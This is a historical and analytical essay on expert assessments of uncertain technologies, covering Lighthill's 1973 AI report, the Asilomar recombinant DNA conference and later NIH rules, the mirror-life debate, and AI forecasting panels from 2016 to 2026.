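Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and a group at Edinburgh wanted an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill worked alone, unlike the panels that have assessed AI since 2016. He described his report as the "highly personal view" of a lay person who had spent two months on the subject.

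Lighthill was an outsider with no stake in the field's funding, but he was less independent than he appeared. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had given him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite a strong one. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

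The council published the survey with four replies in 1973, as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. Lighthill divided AI into three parts:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for practical jobs such as reading handwriting, translating or assembling products.
- Category B was "building robots", a bridge between the other two. It included machines that coordinated a hand and an eye, chess programs, and programs that solved problems in simple imaginary worlds.
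- Category C was the use of computer models to study the brain and nervous system.

Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. He thought the robot work had failed, and that the only good reason to fund it was what it could contribute to the other two. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, as automation moved closer to engineering and the brain models closer to biology. Agar points out the irony that Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group and became one of Lighthill's fiercest critics, had drawn a very similar map for the council in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge.

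### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows explosively with the size of the problem. Suppose a program solves a puzzle by trying every sequence of moves, with ten possible moves at each step. At a million sequences a second, it would take a tenth of a second to check all 100,000 five-step sequences, nearly three hours to check the 10 billion ten-step sequences, and about 32 years to check the million billion fifteen-step sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time, so faster machines alone would not make the method practical.

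Knowledge of the puzzle helps much more. If the program can ignore all but three moves at each step, it has to check only about 14 million fifteen-step sequences, which takes 14 seconds. Researchers called the rules of thumb that narrow a search "heuristics". Lighthill agreed that they worked, but saw that people had to supply new ones for each subject. The best chess programs played like good club players, and he attributed even that mainly to the human skill that went into how they scored positions.

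Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most admired program of the time, written by Terry Winograd at MIT, which could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He praised it warmly but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about so small a subject. A wider one, he argued, would bring back the combinatorial explosion. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever", and that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce a system that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge.

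### The replies

Michie complained that Lighthill had listed the leading American researchers among his influences but had only read their work, without asking for their opinions. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. He also thought "building robots" was a bad name for the middle of the field, because robots were test equipment, like wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics was the link between aircraft engineering and the flight of birds, and that AI researchers were trying to create the equivalent science of intelligence. The comparison suited Lighthill, who had made his name in aerodynamics, though Michie admitted that the new science was still primitive.

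John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, made a similar objection in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that the three categories left out the field's main subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a brain or a machine. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and the purpose of heuristics was to reduce it.

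He also answered Lighthill's comparison of AI with older control engineering methods, which could already land aircraft better than human pilots. Automatic landing suited those methods because the system had radio signals and a clear, straight runway. An aircraft that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy also conceded that AI had been only moderately successful, that some colleagues had published predictions they could not meet, and that many papers described what a program had done without explaining how. He was himself too hopeful about chess, and lost a £250 bet that programs would play much better by 1978.

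The most important reply to Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion came from Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex. He granted that a program would eventually have to develop its own heuristics, and rightly said that nobody could yet know whether or how soon that was possible. The explosion rules out blind search through a large problem, but it cannot rule out intelligence, because people handle large problems every day. Lighthill had shown that the existing programs would not grow into general ones, but he had much weaker grounds for doubting that a different kind of program could learn what people then had to supply by hand.

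His forecast for the twentieth century nevertheless held, since no general system of the kind he described appeared before 2000. He had also declined to base decisions on speculation about later dates. His other judgements held up less well. He called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using programs trained on examples to read handwritten cheques. He also expected AI to break up, but much of it has come together, and by 2026 the same general-purpose models translate, write programs and prove theorems.

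### Where the money went

Hutchins (1996) writes that ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and spread the message that machine translation was hopeless, though the committee had said only that success was not in sight. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins says most research funding stopped for a decade, then revived in the 1980s with new approaches. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, some support continued, but the National Science Foundation did not return to the subject until 1985.

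The ALPAC report probably turned an existing decline in machine translation research into a collapse. The agencies had asked for advice partly because they were already worried about the lack of progress. Nelson (1967), reporting the verdict in *Science*, found that only a few American institutions still had projects, and thought the subject had already lost its appeal.

Confidence in AI fell in Britain for almost a decade after Lighthill's survey. In 1972 a panel of computing specialists had advised the council to give machine intelligence special encouragement. Flowers also received protests from American researchers, including a letter from Nils Nilsson and ten others. The council followed Lighthill anyway, which suggests that his conclusions suited doubts it already had, some of them about cost. Agar also cites evidence that other departments at Edinburgh, which had heavy teaching loads,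 resented Michie's group because it did mostly research and attracted so much publicity. Lighthill later claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by letting the university move Michie aside.

### Forecasts that help to come true

Lighthill was writing for the council, and he acknowledged that its decisions would strongly influence the future of AI in Britain. He also predicted that if the robot work kept failing, it would lose its prestige and then its funding, which came from the council. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", though in Britain this was partly because the council had acted on his forecast.

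A negative report can also distort the evidence available to the next one. Lighthill cited ALPAC's conclusion on translation and added that no later developments had shaken it. But most American funding had stopped, so few projects remained that could have challenged it. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a technology can work. If it can, a well-funded programme has a 50 per cent chance of showing clear progress within six years, while a poorly funded one has a 5 per cent chance. Six years without progress should lower the official's estimate to 33 per cent if the programme was well funded, but only to 49 per cent if it was poorly funded.

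The cuts probably delayed modern translation by much less than twenty years. The methods that succeeded needed far more computing power and machine-readable text than anyone had in 1970, and steady funding for the old methods might have produced only better dictionaries. Lighthill's effect on AI worldwide was smaller still, because the much larger American effort did not depend on the British research council.

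Britain lost more. Sutherland had warned that much British work was already about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that without basic research there would be nobody to train the people who built practical systems. In October 1982 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a report on British AI that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

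## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982, and the later use of its example

While Lighthill was doubting the future of AI, biologists already had a working technique for joining DNA from unrelated organisms and growing the result in bacteria. Some of them thought it might be dangerous, and in July 1974 a committee of American biologists called for a moratorium on certain kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed how the work could resume. The precautions were strict at first, and the US government relaxed them from the end of 1978 as evidence suggested that the risks were low. Asilomar became the best-known example of scientists restraining themselves, and people have proposed it as a model for other fields, including AI.

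### A technique with no record of harm

DNA is the long molecule that carries an organism's genes. In the early 1970s biologists found enzymes that cut it at particular places and leave ends that stick to other DNA cut in the same way. They could then join a gene from one species to DNA from another and put the combination, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied the DNA each time it divided. They hoped bacteria would one day make useful human proteins. American regulators approved the first drug made this way, human insulin, in 1982.

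Most of the work used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. The laboratory strain, K-12, came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Biologists worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus, or a gene for a toxin, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. Nobody had evidence that this could happen.

The advisers therefore had to estimate the chance of a harm that had never occurred, from organisms that mostly did not exist yet.

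### The experiment that Berg postponed

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to see whether a monkey virus called SV40 could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. A later part of the plan would have put DNA from the virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued the federal rules on recombinant DNA research in 1976.

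Several million people had received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccine, and the available follow-up showed no change in the rate or type of cancer. This was reassuring about the virus itself, but it was less informative about the risk of the virus's genes multiplying inside gut bacteria. Berg consulted colleagues, some of whom thought there was a line biologists should not cross until they knew more. That autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

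In January 1973, Berg also organised a smaller meeting at Asilomar on the dangers of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any of them caused cancer in humans. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had insisted on precautions before sharing his own hybrid viruses, recalled that people left less worried about laboratory viruses than when they arrived.

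Meanwhile the technique was becoming much easier. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire about joining DNA from two sources with a new enzyme, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the scientists still there voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking for a committee, and to publish the letter. In it, Singer and Söll wrote that the new hybrids might have "biological activity of unpredictable nature".

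### The moratorium of 1974

The Academy asked Singer who should lead the committee, and she suggested Berg, whose own plans had started the argument. Berg became chair and chose six other scientists, and they met for one day at MIT in April 1974. He recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

In July the committee asked scientists around the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before using animal DNA, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

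Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone observed the moratorium, though some disagreed with it. It had no legal force, but the signatories were leaders of a small field, so young researchers who ignored them risked their careers. It also helped that the moratorium covered only some experiments and would be reviewed at a meeting within months.

A small chance of serious harm was enough to justify such a short pause. If delaying some experiments for seven months did 1 unit of harm and a new epidemic would do 100,000, the pause was worth making if it reduced the chance of an epidemic by more than 1 in 100,000. Nobody estimated the reduction, but few biologists in 1974 could have defended an estimate lower than that. This is a clear case of inductive risk, since there was almost no evidence of danger but the possible harm was enormous. However, the same calculation would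 justify stopping almost anything for seven months, and then for seven more. The committee's plan to meet, look at the evidence and decide kept the moratorium from becoming permanent.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they left out

Berg drew up the final list of guests. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 reporters, who agreed not to publish anything until the meeting ended. No organisation had a representative.

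The organisers chose people for their knowledge of the new technique, so few of those present knew much about how infections spread. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience of organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, also presented experiments suggesting that K-12 posed a low risk of passing its DNA to other gut bacteria, which were some of the best evidence then available about the danger. Fredrickson writes that the working group had considered such calculations, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them properly.

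The conference organisers excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

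The Asilomar meeting left weapons off its agenda, which was an awkward omission. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while secretly building up a biological weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering. The molecular biologists there could hardly have stopped that programme, but the omission meant that they considered only accidents when they discussed the technique's dangers.

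The scientists also had a reason of their own to agree. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them on the first morning that if they could not reach a consensus there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might treat an infected laboratory worker, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into uniting. An agreement on safety would also protect their freedom to run their own laboratories, so their concern for safety is hard to separate from their wish to keep that freedom.

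The scientists disagreed about how much caution was necessary. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. Lewis was the only member of the virus group to hold out for stricter conditions, including the use of weakened bacteria or viruses that could not easily survive outside the laboratory. By the next day the group had moved towards his position. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge had done most to promote the use of such weakened organisms, known as biological containment. It made agreement much easier because researchers could resume work that looked risky without relying on physical barriers and faultless technique.

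The organisers stayed up on the last night writing a statement and put it to the meeting shortly before lunch on 27 February. Stanley Cohen, who had worked with Boyer on the key experiments, objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in bacterial genetics.

### Matching precautions to a guess

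Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match "as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They described four levels of containment and a further group of experiments that they said nobody should do yet.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
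| Low risk | New combinations unlikely to make the recipient more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate risk | Some likelihood of a harmful organism, including much work with animal viruses and mammal DNA | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High risk | Possible severe harm to people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
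| Deferred | Genes from highly dangerous organisms, toxin genes, and large-scale work with potentially harmful products | None considered good enough |

The 1975 "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" acknowledged that its risk levels were not based on measurements. Accurate estimates were hard to obtain because of "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will ...". The levels were instead a ranking based on resemblance. For example, DNA from a monkey seemed more dangerous than DNA from a frog because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

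Ranking experiments by risk is much easier than estimating the probability of harm, and a ranking is useful when laboratories with strong containment are scarce. But it cannot show whether the risks have all been overestimated or underestimated. If every one of these experiments had been harmless, those with monkey DNA would still have ranked above those with frog DNA and would still have required the more expensive laboratory.

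Berg and his co-organisers dealt with this by making the levels temporary. They advised that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as methods improved and estimates of the risk rose or fell. They expected that many hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they then suspected. They also listed what they most needed to know, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. This research deserved high priority, they wrote, but molecular biologists did not usually do it and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

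That was good advice because an official could see from it which facts would justify loosening the rules and who might find them. Its practical flaw was that the rules often restricted the experiments that would have answered the questions most directly.

### The federal rules and the Falmouth meeting

An NIH advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They kept the four levels of physical containment, added graded standards for weakened bacteria, and banned several classes of experiment. In some respects they were stricter than the Asilomar statement. Researchers had to follow them to receive NIH money. Companies were not required to comply, though many later submitted their plans voluntarily.

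The public argument continued after the guidelines were issued. Environmental groups petitioned for public hearings. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it, then allowed it under slightly tighter rules. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

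In June 1977 a group that included specialists in gut infections and epidemics, who had been missing from Asilomar, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They considered whether adding foreign DNA could turn K-12 into a bacterium that spreads disease, and thought it could not. After half a century in laboratories, the strain survived poorly in the human gut, and people who swallowed it usually got rid of it within days. Causing an epidemic also takes many traits working together, so one added fragment of DNA was very unlikely to supply everything K-12 lacked.

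This argument relied on established knowledge, much of which existed in 1975, but it had limits. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, reported to NIH that the participants were unanimous about K-12, and supporters of looser rules repeated this widely before the papers came out. Some participants complained that the report made the meeting sound more reassuring than it had been. They still wanted to know whether K-12 might pass its new DNA to a hardier strain, which could then spread.

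Opinion among the leading scientists changed quickly. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, responded to the moratorium by sending colleagues a 16-page memorandum that asked for tighter restrictions and promised to stop some of his own work. His laboratory then developed a weakened strain for the riskier experiments. After studying K-12 closely, he came to regard experiments with it as harmless and urged NIH to ease the rules. By 1978, members of Berg's original committee were also saying that experience and analysis had sharply lowered their estimate of the risk.

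### The tests by Rowe and Martin

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the most direct test. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and is not known to harm people, into weakened K-12 bacteria. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, then checked whether the mice had caught the virus. This was a good way to detect whether gut bacteria could carry a virus into an animal, because mice respond to a very small amount of polyoma. The rules required the team to work in a maximum-containment laboratory, which added to the delay.

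The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the recombinant DNA caused infection when purified and injected, but far less readily than the virus.

The team also needed to know what the viral DNA would do without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice, and that mice that ate it did not become infected. Since injected DNA could cause an infection the team could detect, the failure of the injected bacteria to do so was informative. The feeding test is less informative about the bacteria, since viral DNA did not infect mice by that route anyway, but swallowing bacteria was the accident people feared most.

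Susan Wright, a historian of science, thinks the scientists designed the test to reassure. According to her account of a planning meeting's transcript, reported in Grist, one participant admitted that starting with known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise. Another wanted "a slick New York Times kind of experiment", and a third called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". By this account, some animals given even the weakened bacteria developed tumours, and no major journal published those results.

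The remarks are damaging because they show that at least some of the planners wanted a particular answer and knew that a harsher test would be more informative. They do not make the mouse results false, and the team did publish the finding that some recombinant DNA could infect mice, which a pure publicity exercise would have been unlikely to do. Using weakened bacteria was also defensible for one purpose, since it tested whether the strains NIH's researchers were using were safe, which NIH needed to know. The test could not show what would happen if the same DNA got into a robust wild strain, and anyone who cited it as proof that gene splicing in general was harmless was claiming too much.

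The tests also had less influence on the rules than their fame suggests. NIH made its first major relaxation of the rules in December 1978, before the main papers on the tests appeared in March 1979. The agency's scientists knew the results before publication, but most of the experts had already accepted the arguments made at Falmouth and at a similar meeting on viruses in England.

After that NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. By the early 1980s most experiments with K-12 needed no special containment. In 1982 the advisory committee decided against making the guidelines purely voluntary, but NIH simplified them and replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review.

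### How much a clean record proves

Supporters of looser rules pointed out that American researchers had completed more than 250 projects by 1978 without harming anyone. This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each project had carried an alarming 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, there would still have been an 8 per cent chance that 250 projects would harm no one.

Containment makes such a record even harder to interpret. Suppose each of the 250 projects had created a dangerous organism, and each laboratory's precautions had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it in. The chance that none escaped would have been 78 per cent. A clean record is therefore expected if the organisms were harmless, and also likely if they were dangerous but well contained. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the organisms, as Rowe and Martin did, or reasoning about their biology,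 as the specialists at Falmouth did.

For the same reason, the absence of an epidemic does not show that the 1974 warning was a mistake. Berg's committee said that one kind of experiment might be hazardous and that nobody knew how likely that was; it did not predict an epidemic. The better argument for calling the warning a false alarm is that later knowledge lowered the estimate of the risk. Grace notes that laboratory-made mutant organisms had generally turned out to be feeble, and that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, which biologists did not know at the time of Asilomar. Some combinations of DNA were therefore probably less new than they had seemed. Few of the scientists who looked back on the fears of 1974 still thought them well grounded, at least for K-12.

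Because of the precautions, laboratories competed for scarce high-containment space, and some experiments waited for years. Fredrickson counts half a decade of recrimination between scientists and the public among the drawbacks. But the precautions also had benefits that did not depend on the fear being correct. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling microbes, and some still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. According to Grace, Berg and the geneticist George Church both regard the encouragement of safer laboratory habits as one of Asilomar's most important results.

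The moratorium was sound because it was short, covered only the experiments that looked worst, and came from people who admitted how little they knew. The 1976 rules are harder to defend as they applied to *E. coli* K-12, and they stayed in force too long. Anderson and Smith had described much of the reassuring evidence at Asilomar, but the organisers had not invited enough people who could judge it. Berg and his co-organisers asked for urgent research on the risks in June 1975, but the best-known results appeared almost four years later. If NIH had held the Falmouth meeting and begun the mouse experiments in 1975, it could probably have relaxed the rules a year or two sooner and had a better answer for its critics.

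### The questions that safety rules did not answer

Other critics were more concerned with what kind of risk the scientists had considered than with whether they had overestimated it. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge residents' panel and later on the NIH advisory committee, argued that the molecular biologists had defined the whole problem as one of laboratory hazards, which made it a technical problem that they were the natural people to solve. Wright added that the growing commercial hopes of industry and universities for the technique pushed the government towards leaving the scientists in charge. Benjamin Hurlbut, a more recent historian, objects that the lesson people have drawn from Asilomar encourages the belief that scientists should decide which dangers are real, and that lawmakers and the public should wait for their verdict.

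In 1975 people were already asking who would own the new organisms, whether anyone should alter human embryos and whether armies would use the technique. The participants in that year's Asilomar conference answered none of these questions, and evidence that the K-12 strain of E. coli is harmless does not help answer them.

The organisers had good reason to keep the agenda narrow for one meeting. In three and a half days the participants barely agreed about bacteria, and they would probably have agreed about nothing if they had taken on eugenics and war as well. That does not explain why the same kind of people continued to set the agenda afterwards, or why the open letter from *Science for the People* was not discussed. The Cambridge panel showed that this was a choice. Its members were not scientists in the field, but they spent months on the evidence and reached a conclusion that most of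 the biologists could accept.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, at a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists, and the programme included weapons and an organism that nobody had yet made. The meeting covered more of the important issues than the 1975 conference had, but its participants agreed on less. They wrote a collection of separate appeals rather than voting on one statement as the 1975 participants had.

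### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each kind of molecule. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, so it would exist only if somebody made it.

Biologists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Advisers are not much worried about these molecules. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert roundtable in January 2025, calls for regulators to distinguish clearly between them and anything that can reproduce.

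Scientists had warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but nobody studied the danger thoroughly for three decades. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation even awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Two of the signatories, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create such organisms (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*) but, like Berg, had turned against their own project.

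They argue that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The bacteria might also escape the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check, and most existing antibiotics would probably not work on them. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that catastrophic harm is plausible and that protecting every species that might be affected would probably be impossible.

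All of this is inference from how ordinary cells work. Asimov Press observes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report, and that nobody knows how such an organism would spread or how deadly it would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. One reason for doubt is that many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. Those who are worried reply, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, that a population without natural enemies might grow even on scarce food. The immune system may also offer some protection. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, a 2026 paper, describes evidence that antibodies can recognise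 some mirror-image building blocks, but concludes that a body relying on that response alone would be poorly defended.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop where experts held varied views about the threat from mirror-image organisms. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. The workshop did not seek a consensus. Several speakers wanted experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror-image molecules, which could reduce the uncertainty without anyone making such an organism.

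Such partial tests matter more here than they did in 1975. Biologists could settle doubts about recombinant bacteria by making them, containing them and giving them to mice. But "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) argues that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". The scientists at Asilomar let most experiments go ahead under containment until they knew more, whereas the 2024 paper would require evidence of safety before anyone made a mirror bacterium. The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were in a similar position, because the only conclusive test of the thing they feared was to build it.

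This standard of evidence is very demanding, and it would be unreasonable for a technology with large benefits. The case for applying it here is that little would be lost by refusing. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity, since chemists should be able to make mirror-image drugs without growing them in mirror bacteria. Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. If both are right, even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs what anyone would lose by abstaining. Some scientists expect larger benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who estimated the economic value of new drugs and materials and argued that making mirror life would speed their development considerably.

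Most estimates put the date at least a decade away. WHO says at least ten years, and Ireland gives a range of 10 to 30. The agreement among estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because public bodies have drawn heavily on the work of the scientists who wrote the 2024 report. The estimates also assume that people pursue the work, which the warning is meant to prevent.

By 2026 the main advisory bodies agreed that nobody should create a mirror organism and were discussing how to prevent it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*, and several private funders said they would not pay for attempts. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for an international forum to define "red lines" and improve monitoring well before the technology becomes feasible. RAND's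 *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because secrecy would invite the competition that everyone needs to avoid.

They have not agreed on where to draw the red line. Banning only the finished organism might come too late, since each advance towards it would make the last step cheaper and open it to more people. But a ban on every mirror-image molecule would stop useful medical research for little gain in safety. WHO reports that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ellington, who had doubted in 2024 that mirror bacteria would survive in the wild, suggested the same line at the National Academies workshop. Another participant thought it was still too early to choose any precautions.

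## Panels on advanced AI, 2016 to 2026

Most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. In 2016, American officials judged that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental work, was further away than that. Since then, a learned society, an international team of experts and a United Nations panel have also assessed the prospect of AI more capable than any that existed when they met. The early panels relied mainly on expert opinion. By 2026, advisers could also measure how fast AI systems were improving. One group of evaluators spent eleven weeks inside a leading company, which then removed most of their best evidence from the published report.

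### "At least decades"

The American government published its forecast in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council coordinates science policy across federal departments, and its members were officials reporting what experts had told them. They wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate general AI from the AI of the day, which did single tasks such as recognising images. Attempts to cross it by expanding such programs had "made little headway over many decades of research". They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". They also thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence across the board in the next 20 years.

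The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy", although it recommended some research on longer-term capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned about such machines for years, welcomed that recommendation, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the result "very promising". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the officials had underestimated AI. They had noted that many people compared its promise to advances in mobile computing. Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) compares it instead to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He speculated that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public.

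The 20-year forecast is still unresolved, because 2036 is ten years away and the systems of 2026 remain worse than people at some kinds of judgement. Later developments have weakened the reasoning behind it. Today's general-purpose models grew out of programs trained on the narrow task of predicting the next word of a text, which is close to the kind of expansion that the council thought had failed. The council relied on a consensus and a record of past disappointments. Lighthill had relied on similar disappointments in 1973, but they are weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried yet.

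Stanford University's panel reported a month before the council. It was appointed by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford launched in 2014 and which appoints a new panel every five years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in fields such as transport, health care and policing. The panel's 17 members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This was sound as a statement about 2016, and it claimed less than the council did. It is also nearly impossible to score, because "imminent" has no date. The panel's focus on cities and services mostly confined it to AI for particular jobs, so readers learned little about general AI from its report.

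### A survey about one route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American learned society, published its own panel's report, AAAI (2025), in March 2025. The society's president, Francesca Rossi, brought together 24 experienced researchers to examine 17 topics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 53 per cent were in North America. Another 19 per cent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

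Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches with more data and computing power was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Asked about priorities, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first, while 23 per cent chose pursuing AGI directly.

If the 475 respondents to the AAAI survey had been a random sample of AI researchers, the figure of 76 per cent would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But they were volunteers, and most worked outside the companies that build the largest systems. The wording of the question probably matters more. It was about whether a particular method would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce it within five years could consistently have answered "very unlikely". In 1949 the hydrogen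 bomb committee gave odds on the whole problem but declined to give them for any particular design, whereas the AAAI question covered a particular method and not the overall prospect of AGI.

Later progress can't settle whether the majority was right, because nobody defined "current approaches". While the panel was working, companies began teaching models to reason step by step using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Respondents might disagree about whether that is scaling or a new approach. The question covered every current approach to AI, but The Decoder's headline mentioned only language models.

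### The International AI Safety Report

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the countries attending commissioned a regular international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD commented on it, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

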